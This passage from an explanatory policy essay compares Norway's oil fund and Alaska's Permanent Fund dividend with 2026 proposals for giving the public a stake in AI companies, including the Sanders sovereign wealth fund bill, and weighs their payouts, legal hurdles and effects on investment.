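| First recipient | The national budget | The state budget and a citizen dividend |

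### How Norway's oil money becomes a fund

Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary 22 per cent tax on profits and a special tax of 71.8 per cent on what remains. On $100 of profit, the state collects $22 from the first tax and $56 from the second, or $78 in total. The state also owns parts of many oil and gas fields, and 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor. If it owned 30 per cent of a field that made $100 of profit, it would keep $30 as an owner and collect $54.60 in tax on the other owners' $70.

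Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct investments immediately under the special tax, and the state refunds the tax value of their losses. The special tax therefore works much like the one Brown described in 1948. Companies have kept drilling, which suggests that a very high tax on this kind of profit need not stop investment if the state also shares the costs.

The fund receives only what the budget does not use. If the state collects 700 billion kroner from oil and the rest of its budget is short by 600 billion, it deposits 100 billion. The first deposit, on 30 May 1996, was just under 2 billion kroner, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The finance speech Arendalsuka 2026* (2026). (This arm of Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, runs the fund.)

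Thirty years later, investment returns make up about two-thirds of the fund's value. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the state had put in 6,285 billion kroner and taken out 687 billion, while the investments had earned 15,210 billion. Much of the rest of the fund's value came from a fall in the krone, which makes foreign shares worth more in Norwegian money.

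The fund lost 0.5 per cent on its investments in the third quarter of 2026 and was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) gives the dollar value as $2.3 trillion.

### What it owns, and how much of that is AI

Norway invests the fund entirely abroad, because spending so much money at home would push up wages and prices. In June 2026, about 72 per cent of the fund was in shares and most of the rest was in bonds. Norges Bank Investment Management's *About the fund* puts the fund's average stake in the world's listed companies at 1.5 per cent. The fund may not own more than 10 per cent of any company except a real estate company, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment areas*. It votes at nearly all shareholder meetings but cannot control a company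 by itself.

Norway's fund profited from AI without any Norwegian official having to predict AI's success. In June 2026, 12 of its 15 largest shareholdings were in companies that make chips, supply chipmaking machines, or sell computing and AI models.

| Type of company | Shareholdings | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Samsung, ASML, SK hynix, Micron, AMD | 2,031 billion kroner |
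| Cloud computing and AI models | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | 1,330 billion kroner |

Together these holdings were worth roughly $350 billion, which was 15 per cent of the fund, or about $63,000 per Norwegian. This total overstates the fund's stake in AI because it includes other businesses, such as Amazon's retail operations and Samsung's phones, but it also leaves out hundreds of smaller holdings.

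The fund can buy shares only in listed companies, so it missed the rise in Anthropic's value before the company went public and cannot yet buy OpenAI. It did have an indirect interest through Amazon and Alphabet, which together hold 28 per cent of Anthropic. If the fund owns 1.5 per cent of each, its indirect stake in Anthropic is about 0.4 per cent, which was worth around $7 billion after the first day of trading. Its American stakes are probably a little below its average. The fund is better placed if the gains go to suppliers, because chip makers are among its largest holdings.

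The AI holdings also expose the fund to larger losses. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) estimates how much the fund would lose if AI disappointed investors. The estimated loss was 18 per cent of the fund's value in a scenario from 2024 and 35 per cent in a similar one from 2025, when AI companies made up more of the market.

Norges Bank nevertheless advised against limiting the fund's holdings in any company, industry or country. It found that a tighter limit on single companies would have consistently lowered returns since 1994, because the fund would have had to sell shares in the most successful ones. A limit on technology shares would also miss companies in other industries whose share prices depend on AI. This is a reasonable argument for a broadly diversified fund, though the period since 1994 was unusually good for the largest American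 companies.

Norway's claim also depends on other governments. Almost 53 per cent of the fund is invested in the United States, and an expert council warned in January 2026 that, in the most extreme case, a foreign government could confiscate some of the fund's assets. Norges Bank adds that the fund is too large to sell its holdings quickly in a crisis.

### The 3 per cent rule

Under Norway's spending rule, the government should over time take about 3 per cent of the fund each year, which is the fund's expected return after inflation. If the fund earns exactly that, it keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. Since 1998 it has earned 4.5 per cent a year after inflation and costs, so it would have grown even without new oil money.

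The rule dates from 2001 and originally allowed 4 per cent. In 2017 every party in parliament except the Progress Party supported the cut to 3 per cent, according to *The budgetary rule*. At the fund's present size, that one percentage point is worth 220 billion kroner a year. The rule is a political guideline that parliament could abandon with an ordinary budget vote, so its strength depends on how many parties support it.

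For 2027 the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A deal in parliament added 7.4 billion, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports. The total of about 616 billion is 2.8 per cent of the fund's September value, or roughly 110,000 kroner ($11,500) for each resident. Parliament spends the money on hospitals, pensions, schools and everything else in the budget rather than paying each resident a share, so a Norwegian's benefit depends on the services they use and the tax they would otherwise have paid.

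The fund now pays for about a quarter of the national budget, and the rule lets spending rise whenever share prices do. The fund grew from about 400 per cent of Norway's non-oil economy in 2023 to about 490 per cent in 2024 (IMF 2025), so the 3 per cent spending limit rose from 12 per cent of that economy to almost 15 per cent. Governments have stayed somewhat below the limit. *The Revised National Budget* (Norwegian Government 2026) put spending for 2026 at 2.7 per cent of the fund.

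This growing dependence worries some economists. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, describes a debate in Norway about adding a limit on public spending itself. If the fund lost 35 per cent, as in Norges Bank's scenario, the 3 per cent guideline would amount to only 429 billion kroner. The government would then be spending 187 billion more than the guideline, equal to almost 9 per cent of the 2026 budget. The rule allows gradual adjustment after a large fall, but it does not specify whose services the government would cut if the fund failed to recover.

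### Alaska: from royalties to dividends

The state of Alaska owns much of the land its oil comes from, so oil companies owe it a royalty (a share of the oil or its value) even if they make no profit. In 1969 the state received about $900 million from selling drilling rights and spent most of it within a few years. That experience helped persuade voters to amend the state constitution in 1976.

The amendment, which the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reproduces, requires the state to put at least 25 per cent of mineral royalties and similar payments into a permanent fund. The state may invest this principal but not spend it. A later law raised the share to 50 per cent for leases issued after 1979. If a company owes a one-eighth royalty on $100 of oil, the state receives $12.50 and saves $3.13 of it under an older lease or $6.25 under a newer one.

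The amendment did not mention dividends. Governor Jay Hammond wanted residents to receive the fund's income directly, partly so that they would defend the fund against politicians. A 1980 law would have paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) because it discriminated against newcomers, and the state paid everyone $1,000 that year instead. Children receive the same dividend as adults.

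The state then adopted a formula based on income the fund had actually received, such as interest, dividends and profits from selling investments. If Y is the fund's total income over the last five years and N is the number of recipients, each person was to get about

0.5 × 0.21 × Y / N.

Suppose the fund earns $5 billion a year, so that Y is $25 billion, and 600,000 people qualify. The formula makes 21 per cent of Y, or $5.25 billion, available and gives half to residents, about $4,375 each. Averaging over five years reduces the swings, but the dividend still varied a lot. It was $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015.

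### The veto, the ruling and the new draw

Oil prices collapsed after 2014 and left Alaska with a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the dividend formula was law and the governor could not veto it.

The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). It held that the constitution dedicates royalties to the fund but does not dedicate the fund's income to dividends. Because that income is state money, the legislature has to appropriate it for dividends every year, and the governor can veto the appropriation. The dividend formula remained in law, but residents could no longer rely on it, since the constitution protects only the fund's principal.

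In 2018 the legislature began to use the fund for ordinary state spending as well. It limited the yearly withdrawal to a percentage of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six financial years. The limit was 5.25 per cent at first and is now 5 per cent. For the year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion, based on the values from 2021 to 2025, and the withdrawal was $4.0 billion.

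Leaving out the most recent year lets officials know the size of the next draw a year ahead, even if markets crash in between. But in a crash, spending would stay high as the fund shrank. If the fund lost 35 per cent of its latest value, a $4.0 billion draw would take 6.7 per cent of what was left.

### How one year's draw is divided

Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that Alaska's Permanent Fund reached $91.9 billion in its latest financial year, after returning 12.4 per cent. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people began receiving a $1,000 dividend, plus $200 for energy costs, in October 2026. The legislature set the amount in an ordinary bill.

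The $1,000 payments cost about $0.6 billion, or 15 per cent of the $4.0 billion draw. The other 85 per cent went to schools, health care, prisons and other services. If the $200 also came from the draw, residents received 18 per cent of the draw in cash. The next table shows what the payments would have been if the draw had been divided differently.

| Part of the draw paid in cash | Dividend per person | Left for services |
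|---|---|---|
| 15% (2026) | $1,000 | $3.4 billion |
| 25% | $1,667 | $3.0 billion |
| 50% | $3,333 | $2.0 billion |
| 100% | $6,667 | $0 |

Before the change, nearly all the money the fund paid out went to residents. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation counts $24.4 billion of dividends up to mid-2018. In the about eight years since then, the fund has paid out $26.4 billion under the new rule, more than in the previous 36 years, and most of it has gone to the state budget.

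### What the dividend does to work

Economists have studied the dividend closely because few other governments have given cash to everyone for decades. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, asked whether the dividend led people to stop working. To estimate what would have happened without it, they compared Alaska up to 2014 with a weighted average of other states, chosen because its employment had closely followed Alaska's before 1982.

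The share of people with a job was almost the same in both. Part-time work was 1.8 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, an increase of 17 per cent. Some people may have cut their hours, while others who would not have worked at all may have taken a part-time job.

Most studies of cash payments to individuals find that recipients work slightly less. Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaskans' spending offset this by creating jobs in shops, restaurants and other local businesses. Employment seemed to fall in industries that sell mainly outside the state and gain little from local spending, which gives their explanation some support. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, also found signs of both effects in the months after payments.

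Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, shortly before the first dividend, and was spending heavily from an oil boom. Either change could have raised employment and hidden a reduction caused by the dividend, and no choice of comparison states can remove this problem. The comparison also had only about five years of earlier data to match. The result is good evidence that the dividend did not cause large numbers of people to leave work, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on employment.

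### Spending, poverty, children and crime

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether Alaskans spend more when the dividend arrives. *Do Consumers React to Anticipated Income Changes?* (Hsieh 2003) used a national household survey and found no noticeable increase, although the same families spent more after tax refunds. *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (Kueng 2018) used transaction records from a personal finance website and found that people spent about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on everyday goods and services within three months.

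Kueng's data are more precise, and he attributes much of the difference to errors in the survey. He also found that richer households quickly spent a larger share of the money, in some cases over half. His data come from users of a budgeting website, who may not be typical, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the poor waste a cash payment and the rich save it.

The effect on poverty is easier to see, since even a small payment can lift a family just below the poverty line above it. *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (Berman, 2018) compared incomes with and without the dividend and found that the dividend lowered the poverty rate among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28 to 22 per cent. This estimate is mostly arithmetic and assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which the employment results make plausible.

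Researchers use year-to-year changes in Alaska's payment to study its effects on children. Chung, Ha and Kim (2016), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Infant Health*, found that an extra $1,000 raised birth weight by about 18 grams on average. That is tiny for a typical baby, but fewer babies were also born at a dangerously low weight.

Other studies compare children born just before and just after the new year. A baby born in late December can qualify for the next autumn's dividend, while one born in early January has to wait another year. Their families are otherwise much alike, so differences between the children probably come from the money. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian (2023), in *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect*, found that an extra $1,000 in the first months of life made a child about 10 per cent less likely to be reported to child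 protection services by age three. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2019), in *Universal Cash Transfers Reduce Childhood Obesity Rates*, found that $1,000 reduced a young child's chance of being obese by as much as 4.5 percentage points. That seems a large effect for one payment and deserves some caution until other studies find the same.

The same three economists studied police records from Anchorage, Alaska's largest city, in *Universal Cash and Crime* (2020). Incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose by 14 per cent the day after the payment and by 10 per cent over four weeks. Property crime fell by 8 per cent and violent crime did not change. The effects were small over a year. Some of the harm comes from paying everyone on the same day, so monthly payments might reduce it.

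### From $1,000 to $20,000

Alaska's 2026 dividend of $1,200 equals about 60 hours of pay for a worker who earns $20 an hour. Hardly anyone can give up a job for that, so the finding that few people do is weak evidence about whether people would stop working if they received $20,000, almost half of what that worker earns in a year. A couple with two children would get $80,000, and both parents might stop working.

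The benefits of an annual payment may not grow in proportion to its size. The first $1,000 can prevent an eviction or buy a pregnant woman better food, but the twentieth $1,000 probably does less. But a family that knows it will receive $20,000 every year can do things that an uncertain $1,000 does not allow, such as moving to another city or training for two years.

An experiment that Sam Altman helped to fund tested larger payments. It gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reported that the first group was 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work than the second, and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. This is still a moderate reduction for $12,000 a year.

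But the participants knew that the money would stop, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. They were also too few to affect local businesses, whereas Alaska pays nearly everyone. If everyone in a country received $20,000, prices could rise, especially for housing, because its supply responds slowly. Neither Alaska nor the experiment can show how large that effect would be. If AI had already removed many jobs, a fall in people's willingness to work might matter much less than it does in these studies.

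### Does the dividend starve services or protect the fund?

Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and the draw provides about two-thirds of the revenue its legislature can spend freely. Money paid out as dividends is therefore unavailable for services such as schools and the police. Raising the 2026 dividend from $1,000 to $3,000 would have cost another $1.2 billion. Supporters of smaller dividends think it odd for a state to send cheques to its richest residents while it struggles to pay teachers.

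Supporters of larger dividends reply that cutting the payment is itself an unusually harsh tax. A cut of $2,000 per person takes $8,000 from a family of four, which is 16 per cent of an income of $50,000 but less than 2 per cent of an income of $500,000. An income tax could raise the same amount at far less cost to poor families.

*Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026) also argues that the dividend gives ordinary Alaskans a little of the investment income that wealthy families elsewhere already have. In 2024 the richest fifth of American households received an average of about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income, while the middle fifth received $1,300. This side seems clearly right about who bears the cost of a cut. Whether a larger dividend is worth a new tax or fewer services is a separate question, and many of the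 same voters oppose all three.

Hammond first argued that dividends protect the fund. If each resident expects a cheque, a legislature that drains the fund will face angry voters. In a 1999 state vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings for government services. The fund grew for decades while politicians left it largely alone, although savings, favourable markets and plentiful other oil revenue also helped.

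Events since 2016 count against a strong version of that claim. Voters have protected the fund itself better than their share of its income. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends and repayment of the money people had lost, but the legislature never agreed to the repayment. Excluding the $200 for energy, the 2026 dividend was below the $1,022 that had caused the uproar ten years earlier.

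A large dividend can also threaten the fund. If Alaska had paid $3,333 per person in 2026 without cutting services, it would have needed to withdraw about $5.4 billion, or 5.9 per cent of the fund. This would have exceeded the 5 per cent rule, but the rule is an ordinary law, so the legislature could exceed it by a simple majority.

Of the $91.9 billion, the state can spend only what is in the earnings reserve, an account for income that the fund has already received. In December 2025 the reserve held about $10 billion that the state had not distributed. If the fund received only $2 billion a year during a long slump and the state kept withdrawing $4 billion a year, the reserve would be empty after five years, although most of the fund would still be there. The state would then have to cut both dividends and services.

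The reserve is also supposed to top up the principal to offset inflation. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that the state made no such transfer for the second year in a row. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment that would merge the two accounts and allow only a sustainable withdrawal each year. This would protect the fund from supporters of both dividends and public spending, but it would not determine how much each side gets.

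### Why AI profits are harder to turn into a fund

Alaska and Norway owned their oil before any company drilled for it. They could refuse to allow drilling, so companies accepted royalties or heavy taxes in return for permission. Sponsors of bills for a public stake in AI companies often cite Alaska as a precedent, but no government owns the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so no royalty is due on them. Governments own some land, water rights and research data that AI companies need and could charge more for these, but a company can often find another supplier.

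A public fund could buy AI shares at the market price, as Norway does. Norway's windfall came from oil, and it buys shares to store that wealth. To capture gains that investors already expect, the public would have to get the shares for less than they are worth, through a gift, a tax paid in shares or compulsion. Existing owners would bear the cost and might sue, whereas Alaska could collect its royalty without anyone giving up shares.

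Oil companies also cannot take an oil field with them. If Equinor's competitors stop exploring because of Norway's 78 per cent tax, the oil stays under the Norwegian sea for another company to extract. An AI company can move its models abroad and train the next one there. But data centres take years to build, and a government can tax sales to its own residents wherever the seller is. These limits give large countries some power to tax AI profits, though probably at a rate well below 78 per cent. A small country with no AI company has even less power, and may do better to invest as Norway's fund does, if it has savings.

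The last difference is risk. Norway sells oil for cash and spreads the cash over about 7,100 companies. A new AI fund that received its capital as shares in a few AI companies would start with the concentration Norway tries hard to avoid. If it sold a tenth of its remaining AI shares each year to buy other investments, and prices stayed level, 81 per cent of the fund would still be in AI after two years. A 70 per cent fall in AI shares at that point would destroy 57 per cent of the fund's value, even if nothing else lost value. Selling faster would reduce this risk but could lower the share price and make the fund weaker insurance against job losses.

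Regular deposits would not necessarily help. When oil prices fell after 2014, Norway's oil revenue shrank, but its fund held mostly shares in companies that did not produce oil. If taxes on AI profits went into a fund full of AI shares, a downturn in AI would reduce both the government's revenue and the value of the savings meant to replace it.

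## Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

The public can get shares in AI companies by buying them, receiving them as a gift or taking them by law. In 2026 each approach had supporters in Washington, and the plans ranged from a few dollars to about $1,000 a year for each American.

### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, would tax large AI companies in shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the US Treasury for a new fund, which would own half of the company. An investor with a 10 per cent stake would end up with 5 per cent. The levy would also halve charitable stakes, so the OpenAI Foundation's would fall from about 22 per cent to about 11 per cent.

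The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, roughly what Anthropic took in every day in the third quarter of 2026. The definition covers developers of large models, data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, and advanced robots. Nvidia and Broadcom would therefore also pay, so the public would share in suppliers' gains too.

A company such as Microsoft, which also sells ordinary software, would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, and the fund would receive half of that business. The bill also bars companies in other lines of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, this could force Amazon and Google to sell their Anthropic shares or move them into their new AI businesses.

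### What the fund would pay

The fund would have been worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5 per cent of the fund's average value, less running costs. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans.

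Paying everyone that much would use up the whole payout, but the bill also lists health care, education, housing and the environment as uses for the money. If Congress divided it as Alaska divided its withdrawal in 2026, with 15 per cent paid in cash, each person would get about $150.

Residents would have no right to even that amount. The bill only authorises Congress to spend the 5 per cent, and a later Congress could spend less, much as Alaska's legislature has cut its dividend.

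The cash for payouts may also be hard to find. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell shares, so unless its managers choose to sell, the money has to come from company dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. Anthropic's policy is to pay no dividends. If the companies together paid 1 per cent of their value in dividends, the fund would receive $70 billion, about $200 per person.

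The bill follows a proposal by two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*. Their later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, suggests that the fund could regularly sell shares, or borrow against them, without losing its influence over the companies. That seems too optimistic. If the fund sold 5 per cent of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in ten years.

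Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses and the federal government will not. Taxpayers would have put in no money, but the payout depends on the fund's value, so a 70 per cent fall in AI shares would cut a $1,000 payment to $300.

### Who would vote the shares

The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion to those that already exist. At Anthropic, this would include a second Class T share, which would give the fund and the Long-Term Benefit Trust equal votes on the four directors whom the Trust now chooses alone.

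Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would choose them from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare this design with the Federal Reserve's. But a party that held the presidency and both chambers of Congress would control every list, and the Supreme Court has struck down similar limits on removal at other agencies.

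The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but they would not have to seek high returns. The directors they appointed could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. If those directors persuaded a company to halve its prices, Americans would gain as customers but would probably receive smaller payments from the fund.

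### Altman, OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman proposed a bigger transfer five years earlier, in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, his American Equity Fund would have taken 2.5 per cent of the value of every large American company, in shares, and of all private land, in cash. Every adult citizen would have received an equal portion. Altman assumed that companies and land would double in value within a decade, to about $160 trillion. A 2.5 per cent tax on that would raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman's estimate was about $13,500 because he expected the tax to reduce those values.

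This levy would take 2.5 per cent of an existing owner's remaining stake each year, leaving 0.975^n of the original stake after n years. It would need about 27 years to take half, which the Sanders bill would take at once. But the levy would apply to large companies in every industry, so it could capture gains that went to companies using AI.

OpenAI's own proposal of April 2026 was vaguer. In a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use their products. OpenAI did not specify where the money would come from and suggested that policymakers and AI companies work this out together.

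By July, OpenAI executives had proposed that leading American AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*. The levy Altman proposed in 2021 would have taken about as much in two years. At recent valuations, 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic together is worth around $170 billion. A fund that paid out a twentieth of this each year could give every American about $25.

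Anthropic (2026) has proposed shares for individuals before any national fund. Its June 2026 policy framework recommends investment accounts for all Americans, which could receive shares in AI companies, among other things. The government already provides similar accounts, called Trump Accounts, with $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants the new accounts to start before AI causes mass unemployment, because they grow slowly. At 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 in 18 years, which would not replace a lost wage.

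Anthropic mentions sovereign wealth funds only as a possible response to unemployment above its historical peaks, alongside taxes on AI use and a basic income. It writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. The Sanders bill names Anthropic among the industry's supporters of a fund, which makes Anthropic's position sound firmer than it was.

A different approach would give shares to workers. Joseph Blasi, a sociologist at Rutgers University, and the economists Richard Freeman and Douglas Kruse argued in *The Citizen's Share* (2013) for much wider employee ownership and profit sharing. This could help employees of companies that use AI profitably, if they keep their jobs, but it would do little for someone whose employer closes because an AI company took its customers.

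### Trump's remarks and what followed

President Trump told reporters on 5 June 2026 that a government stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" and could make Americans rich. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that supporters in the industry had been discussing stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's officials wanted companies to hand over the shares voluntarily, perhaps to pay for dividends to all households.

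Trump's cabinet had not agreed on where the shares should go. Mueller (2026), in *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put them in Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The choice affects who benefits, because Trump Accounts are for children and would leave out most of the workers whom AI might displace in the next ten years.

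In early July, the discussions with OpenAI were still "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI has not announced an agreement since. Anthropic set aside 5 per cent of its shares that October, but for a fund that it owns itself.

### Stakes that governments buy

The US government has already bought shares in other companies. It made 30 such deals between January 2025 and July 2026, for a total of $27 billion, according to Schena (2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). In August 2025 it acquired 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion (Enki AI, *US Government AI Investment*). It paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel, so taxpayers received shares for money they would otherwise have given away. The government also took 15 per cent of MP Materials, which mines rare earths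 (CSIS, *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*).

These purchases do not yet amount to a public fund. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan one, and his adviser Kevin Hassett has called the stakes "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". But Schena points out that no rule sets aside the income for people who lose work to AI. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that oversight is also weaker than for the 2008 bank rescue, which had its own inspector general.

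The table shows what each plan would pay if Americans received 5 per cent of the shares' value every year.

| Plan | How the public gets the shares | Value of the shares | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Tax | $7 trillion | $1,020 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | Gift | $170 billion | $25 |
| US purchases since 2025 | Public money | $27 billion at cost | $4 |

Schena names Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among the countries that have begun to plan AI-focused state funds. The nearest foreign precedent for the Sanders bill is a Swedish proposal from the mid-1970s. The trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies give union funds new shares worth 20 per cent of each year's profits. A company earning 10 per cent a year on its equity would have issued the funds shares worth 2 per cent of that equity each year, so they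 would have owned half the company after about 35 years.

Business owners fought the plan, and in 1983 parliament passed a much weaker version that taxed companies and used the money to buy shares. A centre-right government closed the funds in the early 1990s. They had never sent Swedes a yearly cheque, which may be one reason so few voters defended them.

### Before success or after it

The public can agree on its share while a company is still small, or claim one after the company has succeeded. An early stake costs far less. If the US government had put $100 million into Anthropic at the share price of May 2023, its stake would have been worth about $10.8 billion in December 2026. It could have put $100 million into each of 49 other start-ups, lost everything on them, and still more than doubled its money overall.

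But officials would have had to choose Anthropic as one of the fifty and then keep the shares. The FTX estate owned 8 per cent of Anthropic and sold it all in 2024. A government could avoid choosing companies by asking for a few shares from every company that receives a research grant, cheap public land or access to a state-owned supercomputer. Investors would know about the stake before they invested, and a company that disliked the terms could refuse the help.

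A levy imposed after companies succeed doesn't require predicting which ones will. However, it is less fair to investors who bought shares without knowing that the government would take half. The Sanders bill would impose this kind of levy on OpenAI and Anthropic, but investors in any start-up founded after it passed would know the terms in advance. The bill would therefore be easier to defend as fair to those investors, though they might invest less.

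### Can Congress take shares?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites this rule as an objection to Sanders's plan. If the government had to pay market price, the fund would cost $7 trillion and the public would gain nothing at the start.

Supporters answer that the levy is a tax, and governments do not compensate people for taxes. The levy would not take anyone's existing shares, although each would be worth only about half as much. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. They argue that a tax in shares is no different.

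A later case weakens this argument. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the programme was meant to help growers by keeping prices up. It distinguished the Maryland case partly because the oysters had belonged to the state. The Sanders bill calls AI "a public resource", built from humanity's books, songs and conversations. That may be a good moral argument, but the government does not own those works as Maryland owned its oysters.

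The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, unless it is a tax on income. That rule would make the levy unworkable, because raising $7 trillion would require about $20,500 per resident from every state. Companies in Mississippi would owe $60 billion even if the state had hardly any AI business.

The bill avoids the rule by calling the levy an excise on AI activity, which only has to be uniform across the country. But any company that passes the sales threshold owes shares equal to half its equity, however much AI it sells, so opponents can argue that the levy is really a tax on property. The Supreme Court left open in 2024 whether Congress may tax people's holdings in this way. A cash tax on profits would avoid both problems, since the Constitution plainly allows taxes on income.

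### The effect on investment

Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax, but the bill applies it again whenever a company issues more shares. For every share a new investor buys, the fund receives one for free.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of shares to build a data centre that will be worth what it costs. Before the sale, the fund and the private owners each have $50 billion. Afterwards the company is worth $110 billion. The fund still has half, or $55 billion, the new investors have the $10 billion they paid for, and the original private owners have $45 billion. The original owners would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

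The problem disappears if the company borrows the money or uses its own cash, because the fund then bears half the cost. The rule would therefore push AI companies towards debt and make them more likely to fail in a downturn. It would also discourage them from paying staff in shares, because giving an engineer $1 million of shares would cost the private owners twice as much as paying $1 million in cash.

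Congress could remove the repeated levy, but the fund's stake would then shrink as companies issued new shares. A funding round as large relative to the company as OpenAI's $122 billion round would reduce the stake from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent. Alternatively, the fund could pay for half of the new shares. That would work like Brown's tax, but the government would need a great deal of money.

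The threshold would also lead some owners to turn customers away. The owners of a start-up worth $10 billion would lose about $5 billion if its annual sales passed $200 million. A levy that rose gradually with the company's size would avoid this.

The prospect of losing half also changes which companies can raise money. If investors need $100 billion from a success to make up for the risk of failure, and the fund takes half, the company has to be worth $200 billion. A company that could reach only $150 billion would no longer find investors.

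OpenAI and Anthropic have already spent much of the money that made them valuable, and a one-time levy could not reverse that investment. But it could deter future investment unless investors believed that Congress would not impose another. The Hoover Institution warns that a levy aimed at one industry could discourage future founders or send them abroad. To discourage existing companies from leaving, the bill would tax those that move but keep the same owners or American management. It could not stop founders from starting new companies abroad.

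Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a law would give AI companies more certainty than private deals with whichever president is in office. Their concern about such deals is reasonable. In June 2026, government directives forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline at short notice, and a company that depends on a president's goodwill may feel obliged to offer shares. But many investors would probably prefer the uncertainty of private deals to the certain loss of half their stake.

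### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company makes money when the company's share price rises, which could make it reluctant to delay a dangerous model. If a safety order lowered OpenAI's value by 10 per cent from its November 2026 valuation, a fund that owned half of the company would lose about $62 billion, and one that owned 5 per cent would lose about $6 billion.

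The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the Sanders plan "absolutely nutty" for this reason. According to Columbia Gorge News, he predicts that the companies' current leaders would keep control and that the government would only gain a conflict of interest. He would rather tax the companies directly and have the government build its own AI model outside the market.

But taxing profits also gives the government an interest in them. It already takes $21 of every $100 of profit. A 5 per cent stake would raise its total claim to about $25, which adds little to the existing conflict of interest. The Sanders levy, a 50 per cent stake, would raise the claim to $60.50, nearly triple the current amount. The form of the government's interest also matters, because a regulator can watch a share price fall within minutes of an announcement, while lost tax revenue is harder to see.

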